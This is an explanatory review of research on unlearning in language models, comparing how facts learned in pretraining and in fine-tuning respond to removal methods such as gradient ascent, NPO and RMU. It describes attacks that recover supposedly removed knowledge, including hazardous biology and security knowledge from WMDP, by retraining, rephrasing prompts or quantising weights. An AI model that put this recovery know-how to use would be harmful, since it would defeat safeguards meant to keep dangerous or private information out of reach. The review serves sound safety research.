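# Removing knowledge from language models: why pretrained and fine-tuned facts behave differently

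## How facts enter a language model and what it means to remove them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a developer cannot look up a fact there and delete it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge, such as a private person's address or a step in making a pathogen. How well this works seems to depend on how the model learned the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied the same three methods to real facts from a model's original training and to invented birthdays they had taught it afterwards. Two of the methods seem to have erased most of the birthdays. Accuracy on the real facts also fell,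 but it returned after some further training on other facts, so the methods had mostly hidden the real facts rather than erased them.

### How training writes a fact into the weights

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict text from a very large general corpus. For a text made of tokens (words or fragments of words) $x_1, \dots, x_T$, pretraining adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

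$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the corpus. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues on a much smaller, chosen dataset. In its supervised form each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and the sum runs over the tokens of the response only, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out. Post-training is the name for everything a developer does after pretraining, including instruction and safety training.

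*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a recent example of how much data each training stage uses. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully curated text, then added about 1.9 trillion, and supervised fine-tuning added 330 billion, roughly 2% of the pretraining figure. The developers credit pretraining with most of the model's knowledge. The stages overlap somewhat, since the mid-training mix already contains instruction-following data.

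Underneath, every stage works by the same small operation. The model predicts a batch of text, and the loss $\ell$ measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ records, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

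$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An exposure, meaning one occasion on which a fact appears in the training data, contributes one such nudge, mixed in with the nudges from everything else in the batch. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, model learning as the accumulation of these nudges: the network can recall a fact once the total passes some threshold. Their model leaves out forgetting, which matters in practice. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers slipped fictional facts into pretraining and tracked their probability. Each exposure produced a small gain, and the gain decayed unless the fact came round again.

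A fact therefore needs repetition to survive pretraining. Lu and Zhang mixed invented biographies into web text and trained small models of about 40 million parameters. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. In the 360-million-parameter models of *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Larger models may well need fewer. Still, a fact that a pretrained model reliably recalls probably appeared often in the training data and, because different people wrote the documents, in many wordings and next to many other facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models could apply and combine a fact much better after training on varied material (restatements,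 questions and implications) than after training on one repeated sentence.

Fine-tuned facts in unlearning research are learned very differently. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the standard test bed, *TOFU*, by having GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. They then fine-tuned models on the 4,000 pairs for five epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32. Over the resulting 625 gradient steps, each pair appeared five times in the same words. Five exposures were enough here, while eight rarely were in Lu and Zhang's runs, probably because the *TOFU* models were far larger and already fluent, and because there was little other text between repetitions.

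Maini and colleagues had good reasons for this design. Because the authors in the dataset are invented, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues also expected deletion requests to come mostly from private people who appear in few documents, and an invented author on whom the model was only lightly trained resembles such a person. This argument is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because the relevant biology may be spread across thousands of papers.

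### The unlearning methods

An unlearning method takes two sets of examples: a forget set, whose knowledge is to go, and a retain set, whose knowledge is to stay. The ideal result is the model that would have come from training without the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, note that retraining from scratch is the best method in principle and often intractable in practice. (Data filtering, which takes the material out of the corpus before pretraining, aims at the same result from the other end.) Most practical methods instead fine-tune the finished model on a combined loss, which Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write in a general form:

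$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\big) + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly training protects the retained knowledge. The retain term is usually the ordinary prediction loss, and the methods differ mainly in the forget term.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. For a prompt $x$ with true answer $y$, the forget loss is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Minimising the loss lowers this probability, but the loss has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the gradient does not shrink even after the classifier has stopped predicting the answer, so the weights diverge. Language models trained this way end up producing gibberish.

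**Gradient difference** adds the retain term: ascent on the forget set, ordinary descent on the retain set.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** puts a brake on the ascent. Its forget loss compares the current model with a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before unlearning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

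Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 when the answer's probability is a hundredth of its original value, so examples that the model has stopped producing have almost no effect on its parameters. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any $r$ and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

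**Representation misdirection (RMU)** acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. *TULIP* (2026) describes training as pushing the activations for forget-set text at one chosen layer towards a random direction, scaled to a fixed length, while the retain term keeps the activations for other text near their original values. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The first version of the method used a less arbitrary direction, the difference between the activations for two prompts, one casting the model as a novice in a subject and the other as an expert.

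**Training on wrong answers** is ordinary fine-tuning on false statements. Deeb and Roger took multiple-choice questions, wrote out each incorrect option as a sentence, and trained the model on those sentences.

**Training to say "I don't know"** is also ordinary fine-tuning, with that reply as the target for every question in the forget set.

### Suppression, removal and four kinds of resistance

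A survey, *SoK* (2025), classes gradient ascent and its variants as "removal-intended" unlearning. The word "intended" is needed because none of the six losses measures what the weights still hold. Five measure only the text the model produces, and RMU measures activations at one layer. A method can thus reach a low loss through suppression, in which the model stops giving the fact while its weights still contain it. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the fact and nobody can recover it from them.

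Suppression is common. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three models and found that much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back when the prompt emphasised certain keywords, with no change to the weights. Training a model to say "I don't know" is an especially clear case. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that a new response template leaves the original knowledge in place, and experiments by Krishnan and colleagues support this. A small model that had learned to refuse questions about invented people still scored at least 98% when asked to complete their biographies.

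Researchers who report that a fact "resists removal" may have any of four things in mind, and most experiments measure only one or two.

A fact is *slow to suppress* if the model stops giving it only after many steps of unlearning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this in models that take images as well as text. It tracks accuracy on the forget set after each epoch of unlearning, with identical settings for the facts being compared.

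Knowledge can be *recoverable after suppression*. This depends on how much of it an attacker or a later round of benign fine-tuning can bring back, regardless of how fast the first drop was.

Removing a fact can damage other knowledge. Chew and colleagues define this damage as the drop in score on held-out concepts once the score on the target has fallen below a set threshold. Facts share weights, so changing one also changes others, and the degree to which this happens is their entanglement. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) applied gradient ascent to Wikipedia passages in an eight-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on questions about those passages fell by 9.3 percentage points, on other passages from the same subject area by 3.6, and on passages from unrelated areas by 2.9. This is a poor trade-off for a method with no retain term, since accuracy fell nearly a third as much on unrelated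 passages as on the target passages.

Lastly, a fact can be *robust to incidental forgetting*, which means the model retains it through later training on other data that is not meant to remove it. Measuring this does not require an unlearning method.

The four need not go together. Refusal training suppresses a fact quickly but leaves it almost fully recoverable. Gradient ascent without a retain term can badly damage a model, and even then Deeb and Roger could often recover the target facts. The statement that pretrained facts are harder to remove therefore combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

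### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal precisely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training documents contained that date. Someone trains a model on those documents and applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from those in our world, though they may differ through the randomness of training.

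Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The condition is that their mutual information is zero:

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two possible founding years are equally likely beforehand, it lies between 0 and 1 bit. At 0 bits, even a person with full access to the weights and unlimited computing power could guess the year no better than chance. The definition applies only to questions that general knowledge cannot settle. Anyone who knows roughly what the organisation is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and an unlearning method should not have to remove that general knowledge.

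Some removal methods fail this condition by design. If a developer trains the model on the wrong year, that year is 1949 in our world and 1948 in the other, so the final weights still depend on the truth. Gradient ascent also fails if it pushes the probability of the true year far below that of the neighbouring year, because the unusually low probability reveals which year is true. A model with every weight set to zero meets the condition, but it has lost everything else too, so any measure of removal has to come with a measure of what the model has kept.

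### The retraining test

Computing this quantity would require training large models in many alternative worlds, which nobody can do, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They start with independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest, and randomly split them into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They apply the unlearning method to both sets. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Since $T$ holds no information about $V$, any answers that return must have still been in the weights after unlearning. The attack works when the method has trained the model to suppress answers in general, because training on $T$ undoes the suppression for $V$ too.

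In their experiments $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by blocking a single format. They tried six learning rates, trained for up to six epochs, kept the best accuracy and averaged over two choices of $V$. The summary figure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

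The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format may raise its score as well.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the questions have four options and the original model scores 80% on $V$ after retraining. The unlearned model scores 28% straight after unlearning, which looks like success, but 72% after retraining on $T$. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%, so most of the knowledge was still there. If unlearning had removed everything, the model would be guessing and score 25%, for a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. The scale therefore runs from about 31% to 100%, and a rate in the low thirties can mean that nothing came back. Subtracting the guessing level from both accuracies gives (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 85%, but Deeb and Roger do not make this correction. The minimum rate also depends on the original model's score. If that score were only 50%, guessing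 would give a recovery rate of 50%, so rates from different datasets are not directly comparable.

Deeb and Roger measured the baseline by running the retraining on a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. That model's best score was 31.2%. Some of the excess over 25% may come from keeping the best of many runs on a small test set.

Recovering facts proves that the method had only suppressed them, but failing to recover them does not prove removal. A method might hide each fact separately, in a different part of the network, and then training on $T$ would not recover $V$. To check whether retraining can recover selectively hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model whose knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set, so that the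 model had to withhold some birthdays and give others. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. Retraining can evidently undo fairly selective hiding, at least in this artificial case. The test cannot assess skills such as programming, because a skill does not divide into independent facts.

### What differs between a pretrained and a fine-tuned fact

Provenance is the training stage in which a model acquired a piece of knowledge. In most experiments, at least seven other things change along with provenance, so it is not a single cause.

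| | Typical pretrained fact | Typical fine-tuned fact in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Learned earlier, with much other training afterwards | Learned last, just before unlearning |
| Number of exposures | Tens to thousands or more, spread out | A handful, close together |
| Wording | Many phrasings and contexts | One phrasing or a few templates |
| Entanglement | Learned among related facts | Largely isolated |
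| Size of the weight update | Built up over all of pretraining | A few hundred steps |
| Content | Real | Invented |
| Earlier checkpoint | No capable version of the model from before the fact | The pretrained model itself |

Chew and colleagues' argument relies heavily on the last row. They point out that a developer can undo fine-tuning without losing other knowledge by restoring the saved pretrained weights, so a method that reverses fine-tuning has a known target. Pretrained knowledge has no such target, and under their assumptions removing it always causes some loss of other knowledge. This comparison slightly understates the difficulty of removing fine-tuned facts, because restoring the old weights preserves only knowledge from before fine-tuning. In TOFU, the retain set consists of other invented authors from the same fine-tuning data, and the old checkpoint contains no information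 about them.

Deeb and Roger's birthdays and historical dates differ in nearly every row of the table, so their comparison shows a gap but not its cause. Finding the cause requires changing one row at a time. Krishnan and colleagues vary exposures by training small models from scratch on invented biographies, with one group repeated ten times as often as another. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) keep the facts the same but vary their wording and whether they share a passage with facts that must stay. They worked only with fine-tuning because pretraining a model on a large enough controlled corpus was beyond their budget.

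## Experiments that apply the same removal method to pretrained and fine-tuned facts

Seven studies from 2024 to 2026 apply the same unlearning methods to pretrained and fine-tuned facts. Most report that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn, but they define "easier" differently. Only Deeb and Roger checked whether further training on other facts brings the unlearned ones back.

### Which facts return after retraining

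Deeb and Roger ran their main comparison on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Three of their four datasets hold facts the model learned in pretraining. *Years* asks for the dates of major twentieth-century events, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. Another takes questions from MMLU, a standard multi-subject exam for language models, and sorts them into ten broad categories so that the answers in one category help little with the others. WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of the hazardous-knowledge test. Because the original repeats some facts across questions and includes questions that test a skill, Deeb and Roger filtered its biology and computer security questions from 3,260 to 785. The fourth dataset, the invented birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random birth years.

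Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to each dataset. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy on the forget set, and training on wrong answers lowered it less.

Retraining then brought accuracy on the three pretrained datasets back close to its original level, with a recovery rate of at least 88% for every removal method. For the birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU.

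The recovery rate of just under 35% is about what one would expect if gradient difference had removed the birthdays completely. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the model that had learned them answers 98% correctly, as in Deeb and Roger's layer-freezing experiment with similar data, full removal would give a recovery rate of 31.2/98, or about 32%. Pure guessing among four options would give 25/98, or about 26%. Each measured accuracy also has a sampling error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

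The 88% recovery rate for pretrained facts is harder to attribute to guessing. If the original model scored a hypothetical 60% on one of these datasets, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. But a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%, which is about four fifths of the original margin over guessing.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed on pretrained facts because the retain term limited removal. They increased the strength of RMU on *Years* until accuracy on retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, which left the model nearly useless, but retraining still recovered most of the dates. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model that RMU's developers had released, so a poor implementation of RMU is unlikely to be the reason removal failed.

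The RMU result on birthdays shows that not every method easily removes a fine-tuned fact. Deeb and Roger noticed that RMU generalises more than gradient difference, and works better when the unlearning text is only related to the test questions. RMU may have trained the model to block birthdays as a topic, and retraining on a few birthdays may then have unblocked the rest. Gradient difference directly lowers the probability of each answer, which may have been enough to undo the learning of these lightly trained facts.

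Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse, as earlier experiments on small models had suggested. They had only one fine-tuned dataset and leave it to others to test how general the result is.

### A correction that reversed the birthday result

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported the opposite for birthdays. Retraining recovered them after unlearning, just as it recovered the pretrained facts, and that version concluded that no method removed much from any of the four datasets.

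A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then asked about duplicate names. The random generator had produced a few names more than once, with different birth years. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with new, unique pairs and reran the experiments. Retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The results for the three pretrained datasets did not change.

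The contrast between pretrained and fine-tuned facts emerged from a bug fix. Deeb and Roger had included the birthdays for another reason: the retraining test requires independent facts, and random pairs are certain to be independent. They do not explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect. The corrected result held over several rounds of fine-tuning and unlearning, but because a handful of repeated names can reverse it, it needs replication on other fine-tuned data, preferably with the same retraining test, which none of the six other studies used.

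### How quickly a model stops giving the answer

In October 2026 Chew and colleagues released GEMMU, an image-and-text benchmark of 139 real concepts (people, landmarks, car brands and fruits) that the models know from pretraining. For comparison, they added 40 invented people, with portraits and biographies from an earlier benchmark, and 40 invented landmarks, and taught these to the models by fine-tuning.

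They then ran NPO with identical settings on real and invented faces, and on real and invented landmarks, in two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. In both models, the score on the invented concepts fell sharply within the first epoch, while the score on the real ones declined much more slowly.

The gap narrows when Chew and colleagues average over eight unlearning methods. They attribute this to some methods removing almost nothing and others making the model collapse, since real and invented concepts score similarly in both cases. The clear separation under NPO is therefore partly due to the choice of a method that works at an intermediate strength.

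Identical settings are a reasonable way to compare speed. But a learning rate that is gentle for a fact from pretraining may be harsh for one that a few epochs of fine-tuning put in place. The experiment shows that the invented concepts need less unlearning, and leaves open whether a stronger dose could remove the real ones cleanly. The wider results from GEMMU are discouraging on that point. On Qwen3-VL, NPO lowered accuracy on picture questions about the real target concepts from 88.8% to 68.6%, and on retained concepts from 86.7% to 65.4%, so it did about as much damage to what should stay as to what should go. (These are multiple-choice questions with new pictures of each concept.)

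After RMU, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on picture questions about real target concepts fell from 88.8% to 2.5%. When a question named the concept in words, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The model could no longer connect the picture to the name, but it retained the facts. Chew and colleagues measured the speed of forgetting with picture questions, so the quick collapse for invented faces may partly reflect the loss of a newly learned link between a portrait and a name, and the biography may have survived longer.

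Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices. Chew and colleagues list this as a limitation because training all the weights may lead to different behaviour.

### The same facts with and without fine-tuning

The experiments with birthdays and landmarks compare real facts with invented ones, so the facts differ in content as well as in training stage. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) used only real facts in *Anatomy of Unlearning*. Their benchmark, DUET, has 28,600 short-answer questions drawn from the public database Wikidata, such as what the capital of Poland is. They kept a fact only if LLaMA-3.1-8B already gave an answer close in meaning to the correct one. Each fact also has a popularity score, which counts the Wikipedia links for the two things the fact connects, across language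 editions and sister sites.

They prepared two versions of the model. One is the released checkpoint, which acquired the facts only through pretraining. The other is the same checkpoint after LoRA fine-tuning on all of DUET. They then tried to remove either the most popular 5% or the rarest 5% of the facts about cities (482 facts each) and measured retention on 500 other city facts.

The scores below are ROUGE-L scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the reference wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. A successful method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Every run used two epochs and the same learning rate.

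| Facts to forget | Method | Pretrained only: forget | Pretrained only: retain | Fine-tuned: forget | Fine-tuned: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | None | 0.766 | 0.871 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| Popular | Gradient ascent | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Popular | Gradient difference | 0.908 | 0.884 | 0.220 | 0.760 |
| Popular | NPO | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.364 | 0.849 |
| Rare | None | 0.691 | 0.871 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
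| Rare | Gradient ascent | 0.476 | 0.717 | 0.350 | 0.931 |
| Rare | Gradient difference | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.987 |
| Rare | NPO | 0.450 | 0.790 | 0.428 | 0.944 |

Gradient ascent is supposed to make the correct answer less likely, but for popular facts it raised the pretrained model's score from 0.766 to 0.918. In the fine-tuned model, the same procedure cut the score from 0.935 to 0.206. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as additional fine-tuning on familiar material in the pretrained model, which they describe as unintended relearning.

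The researchers' own follow-up test makes it unlikely that the pretrained model learned the facts better. They asked another language model to judge whether the answers were factually right, whatever their wording. By this measure, gradient ascent lowered the pretrained model's accuracy on popular facts from 0.915 to 0.804. Overlap with the reference wording rose while the answers got worse, so the rise probably reflects a change in the form of the answers, for example towards the short answers that DUET expects. It is not obvious how gradient ascent would cause this change, since it never rewards the model for a correct answer.

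The difference between the two models also appears in judged accuracy. On popular facts, the fine-tuned model's judged accuracy fell from 0.862 to 0.261, more than five times the drop in the pretrained model. For rare facts the drops were almost the same, 0.22 in the pretrained model and 0.27 in the fine-tuned one. In LLaMA, then, fine-tuning made a large difference to forgetting mainly for well-known facts, which presumably appeared often in its training data.

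Popular facts were also harder to suppress than rare ones in the pretrained model, but easier in the fine-tuned model. A smaller test on a mixture of subjects showed the same reversal. Any rule that popular facts resist unlearning therefore has to specify which training came last.

Borisiuk and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B behaves much like LLaMA. With Google's Gemma-7B, however, gradient ascent cut the pretrained model's score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032, with no sign of a rise, and badly damaged performance on the retain set. Two other methods, gradient difference and NPO, gave the reverse of the LLaMA result on Gemma, although Borisiuk and colleagues describe the Gemma results as the same qualitative pattern. Both methods lowered the pretrained model's score considerably, but the fine-tuned model hardly forgot popular facts under gradient difference (0.994 to 0.965) or NPO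 (0.994 to 0.961).

LLaMA already knew every fact that DUET calls fine-tuned knowledge, so the comparison is between knowledge from pretraining and the same knowledge after recent fine-tuning. In LLaMA, fine-tuning made the popular facts much easier to suppress, which shouldn't happen if difficulty depends only on when a model first learned a fact. Perhaps fine-tuning gave the model a new, shared way of answering this type of question, and unlearning broke that while leaving the older knowledge in place. Borisiuk and colleagues could have tested this by retraining the unlearned model on some of the facts, but they did not.

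The fine-tuning data also included the retain set. The fine-tuned model started at 0.990 on those questions and had just been trained on them in the exact format of the test, which helps explain why Borisiuk and colleagues report 10–50% better retention for it. Even so, when the forget set contained popular facts, the fine-tuned model scored lower on the retain set after gradient ascent (0.733) than the pretrained model did (0.864).

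### What else the model loses

A model can stop giving the target answers but also lose much of its other knowledge. Three studies found this damage in different places.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tried to remove everything a model knows about one person. Their targets were 20 celebrities that Llama2-7B knew from pretraining and 20 of TOFU's invented authors, which it had learned by fine-tuning. Each target had 20 questions, and for celebrities they kept only questions the model could answer. They unlearned one person at a time with five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO with a retain term, KL minimisation (gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text) and preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

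Targeting a celebrity reduced the model's knowledge of other people about as much as the rest of its knowledge. But when the target was an invented author, three of the five methods (gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation) did the most damage to the model's knowledge of other invented authors. Ma and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned knowledge is more fragile than pretrained knowledge.

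In their results for the chat version of Llama2-7B, preference optimisation on a single author cut the ROUGE score on questions about the *other* invented authors from 0.98 to 0.08. The score fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on real authors and rose slightly on general world facts. The model still gave the correct answers about the other invented authors an average probability of 0.72, down from 0.99, and its accuracy in picking the right answer from a list barely changed. Most of this damage came from refusal spreading to every question of the same kind.

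This qualifies the idea that fine-tuned facts are isolated. They may have few connections to the rest of the model's knowledge, but they are closely tied to one another because the model learned them together from similarly worded questions. A benchmark that tests retention only on general knowledge will miss damage to other fine-tuned facts.

In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning had much larger side effects for pretrained knowledge than for fine-tuned knowledge. They tested gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO on LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model for images and text. For fine-tuned knowledge, they fine-tuned the model on 100 invented people and then unlearned 50. For pretrained knowledge, they chose 45 celebrities that the model knew well and unlearned 20.

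Accuracy on the targets fell for both the invented people and the celebrities, so the methods did suppress pretrained facts. But the model lost over 90% of its original score on MMBench, a general test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts, after unlearning the celebrities, compared with at most about 10% after unlearning the invented people. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that pretraining ties a celebrity to many other people and things, and that unlearning therefore cannot single out the target.

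A gap this wide would be important if it arose because one set of facts was pretrained and the other fine-tuned. There were fewer celebrities to remove, which should have made the task easier, so the difference in number cannot explain the result. The choice of which weights to train might explain it. Kawakami and colleagues say they used LoRA in the fine-tuned experiments but do not say whether they did for the celebrities. Elsewhere they show that such choices can have a large effect. Gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 (35%) when it changed only the language model, but only to 71.1 (about 5%) when it also changed the layer that connects the language model to the image encoder.

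A second experiment makes it even less certain that the damage from unlearning depends on whether the facts were pretrained or fine-tuned. Kawakami and colleagues unlearned 50 invented people in five rounds of ten, as a developer might when deletion requests arrive over time. By the end, the model had lost almost all of its general ability. Repeated gradient ascent can evidently ruin a model even when every target is a fine-tuned fact, so the damage can be attributed to pretraining only if both kinds of fact are unlearned in comparable amounts and ways.

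In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning with knowledge editing, which developers normally use to correct facts in a model. Some editing methods find and change the weights that seem to store a fact, and others store the correction in an added memory. The researchers used these methods for unlearning by making a refusal the "corrected" answer. They tried to remove 40 general facts learned in pretraining, such as who wrote a famous play, and the fine-tuned answers to 20 questions about invented business contracts from a dataset called PISTOL.

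The table gives ROUGE-1 scores (single-word overlap) for some of the methods on Llama2-7B. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.82 on the general facts and 1.00 on the contracts.

| Method | Type | Pretrained facts: forget | Pretrained facts: retain | Fine-tuned facts: forget | Fine-tuned facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | Unlearning | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
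| WISE | Editing | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | Editing | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model when the targets were pretrained facts, but removed most of the contract answers with moderate damage. This result agrees with the first *PULSE* comparison and also held for a second model, Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit, by contrast, suppressed the targeted pretrained facts and kept most of the others, but on the contracts it erased the retain set along with the targets. Li and colleagues conclude that editing works better on pretrained knowledge and basic unlearning on fine-tuned knowledge, and suggest that the two training stages may store knowledge by different mechanisms.

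The contracts may be a difficult case for editing. AlphaEdit is designed to change one association without affecting how the model handles other inputs. This is probably easier for unrelated facts about plays and countries than for hundreds of almost identically worded contract questions about companies with random names. The two forget sets also differ in size, and a larger set means more steps of gradient ascent, which could explain some of the damage seen when removing pretrained facts. The results do show that the ranking of methods depends on the test data. A developer who chose a method based on tests with invented contracts could pick one that ruins the model when used to remove real knowledge.

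### A method that suppresses both kinds of fact

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, report that their method works on pretrained as well as fine-tuned facts. It makes the model respond to a question about the target as it would respond to a question it cannot answer. First they collect reference prompts that the model already declines, either because they are harmful or because they ask about things that do not exist. They then compute the average activation at a chosen layer for these prompts and for the forget set, and take the difference:

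$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{forget}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}} a(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. Finally, they train one weight matrix in that layer so that prompts from the forget set produce $a(x) + r$, while prompts from the retain set produce the same activations as before. A question about the target then puts the model in the same internal state as a question about an imaginary country, and the model outputs a reply that it cannot answer.

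Shen and colleagues tested pretrained knowledge by unlearning single general facts from Llama2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. The score on the target fact fell to 0.000 in all three models. The score on retained facts was at least 0.977 in Llama and Qwen and 0.859 in Gemma.

They did not compare these results directly with those for fine-tuned data, but their summary measure makes it possible. The deviation score combines the forget score $F$ and the retain score $R$ into a distance from the ideal result:

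$$\text{deviation} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1 - R)^2}.$$

The basic version of the method had deviation scores between 5.9 and 7.8 on fine-tuned contracts from PISTOL, and between 13.1 and 14.9 on TOFU's invented authors, which were also fine-tuned. Applying the same formula to the pretrained results gives about 2 for Llama and Qwen and 14 for Gemma. By this measure, pretrained facts were easier to unlearn than fine-tuned ones in Llama and Qwen but harder in Gemma, which scored 6.3 on the contracts and 13.1 on the invented authors. The comparison favors the pretrained facts in all three models, because Shen and colleagues removed them one at a time.

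The results for Llama and Qwen are good evidence against a strong version of the claim about provenance, which holds that suppressing a pretrained fact unavoidably does heavy damage to the facts that should stay. A suitable method can suppress a pretrained fact with little harm to the others.

It is much weaker evidence about removal. The method is meant to redirect the model towards a refusal, and its success is judged only by the model's answers. Shen and colleagues tried several attacks on unlearned PISTOL data, including paraphrasing the questions, skipping the altered layers and storing the weights at lower precision. These recovered little, with forget scores of at most 0.167. But they did not retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts, and they attacked only fine-tuned knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, both birthdays and pretrained facts came back after RMU, which also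 redirects activations, and the same might well happen here. Methods of this type may work on both kinds of fact because they change how the model responds to a question and leave the stored answer in place.

### Invented facts or fine-tuned facts

After the correction to the birthday data, a reader asked Roger whether the birthdays were easy to remove because they were synthetic or because the model had learned them in fine-tuning. The reader suggested spreading the invented facts through the pretraining corpus to see whether they would become harder to unlearn.

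Roger thought the answer was unclear and that both fine-tuning and the content of the facts probably played a part, but guessed that fine-tuning accounts for most of the effect. Models can memorise phone numbers and other arbitrary strings that appear only a few times in pretraining, so random content alone does not prevent a model from storing something. Earlier experiments had also found the effects of fine-tuning easy to reverse. But researchers had found it surprisingly hard to plant invented facts during pretraining, which suggests that content may matter too. Roger knew of no experiment that made exactly the right comparison.

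DUET gives Roger's guess some support. It uses real facts for both versions of the model, and the popular ones were still far easier to remove from LLaMA after fine-tuning. The Gemma results weaken that support, and further training on facts a model has already learned differs from training on new ones. None of the seven studies tests invented facts that a model learned during pretraining.

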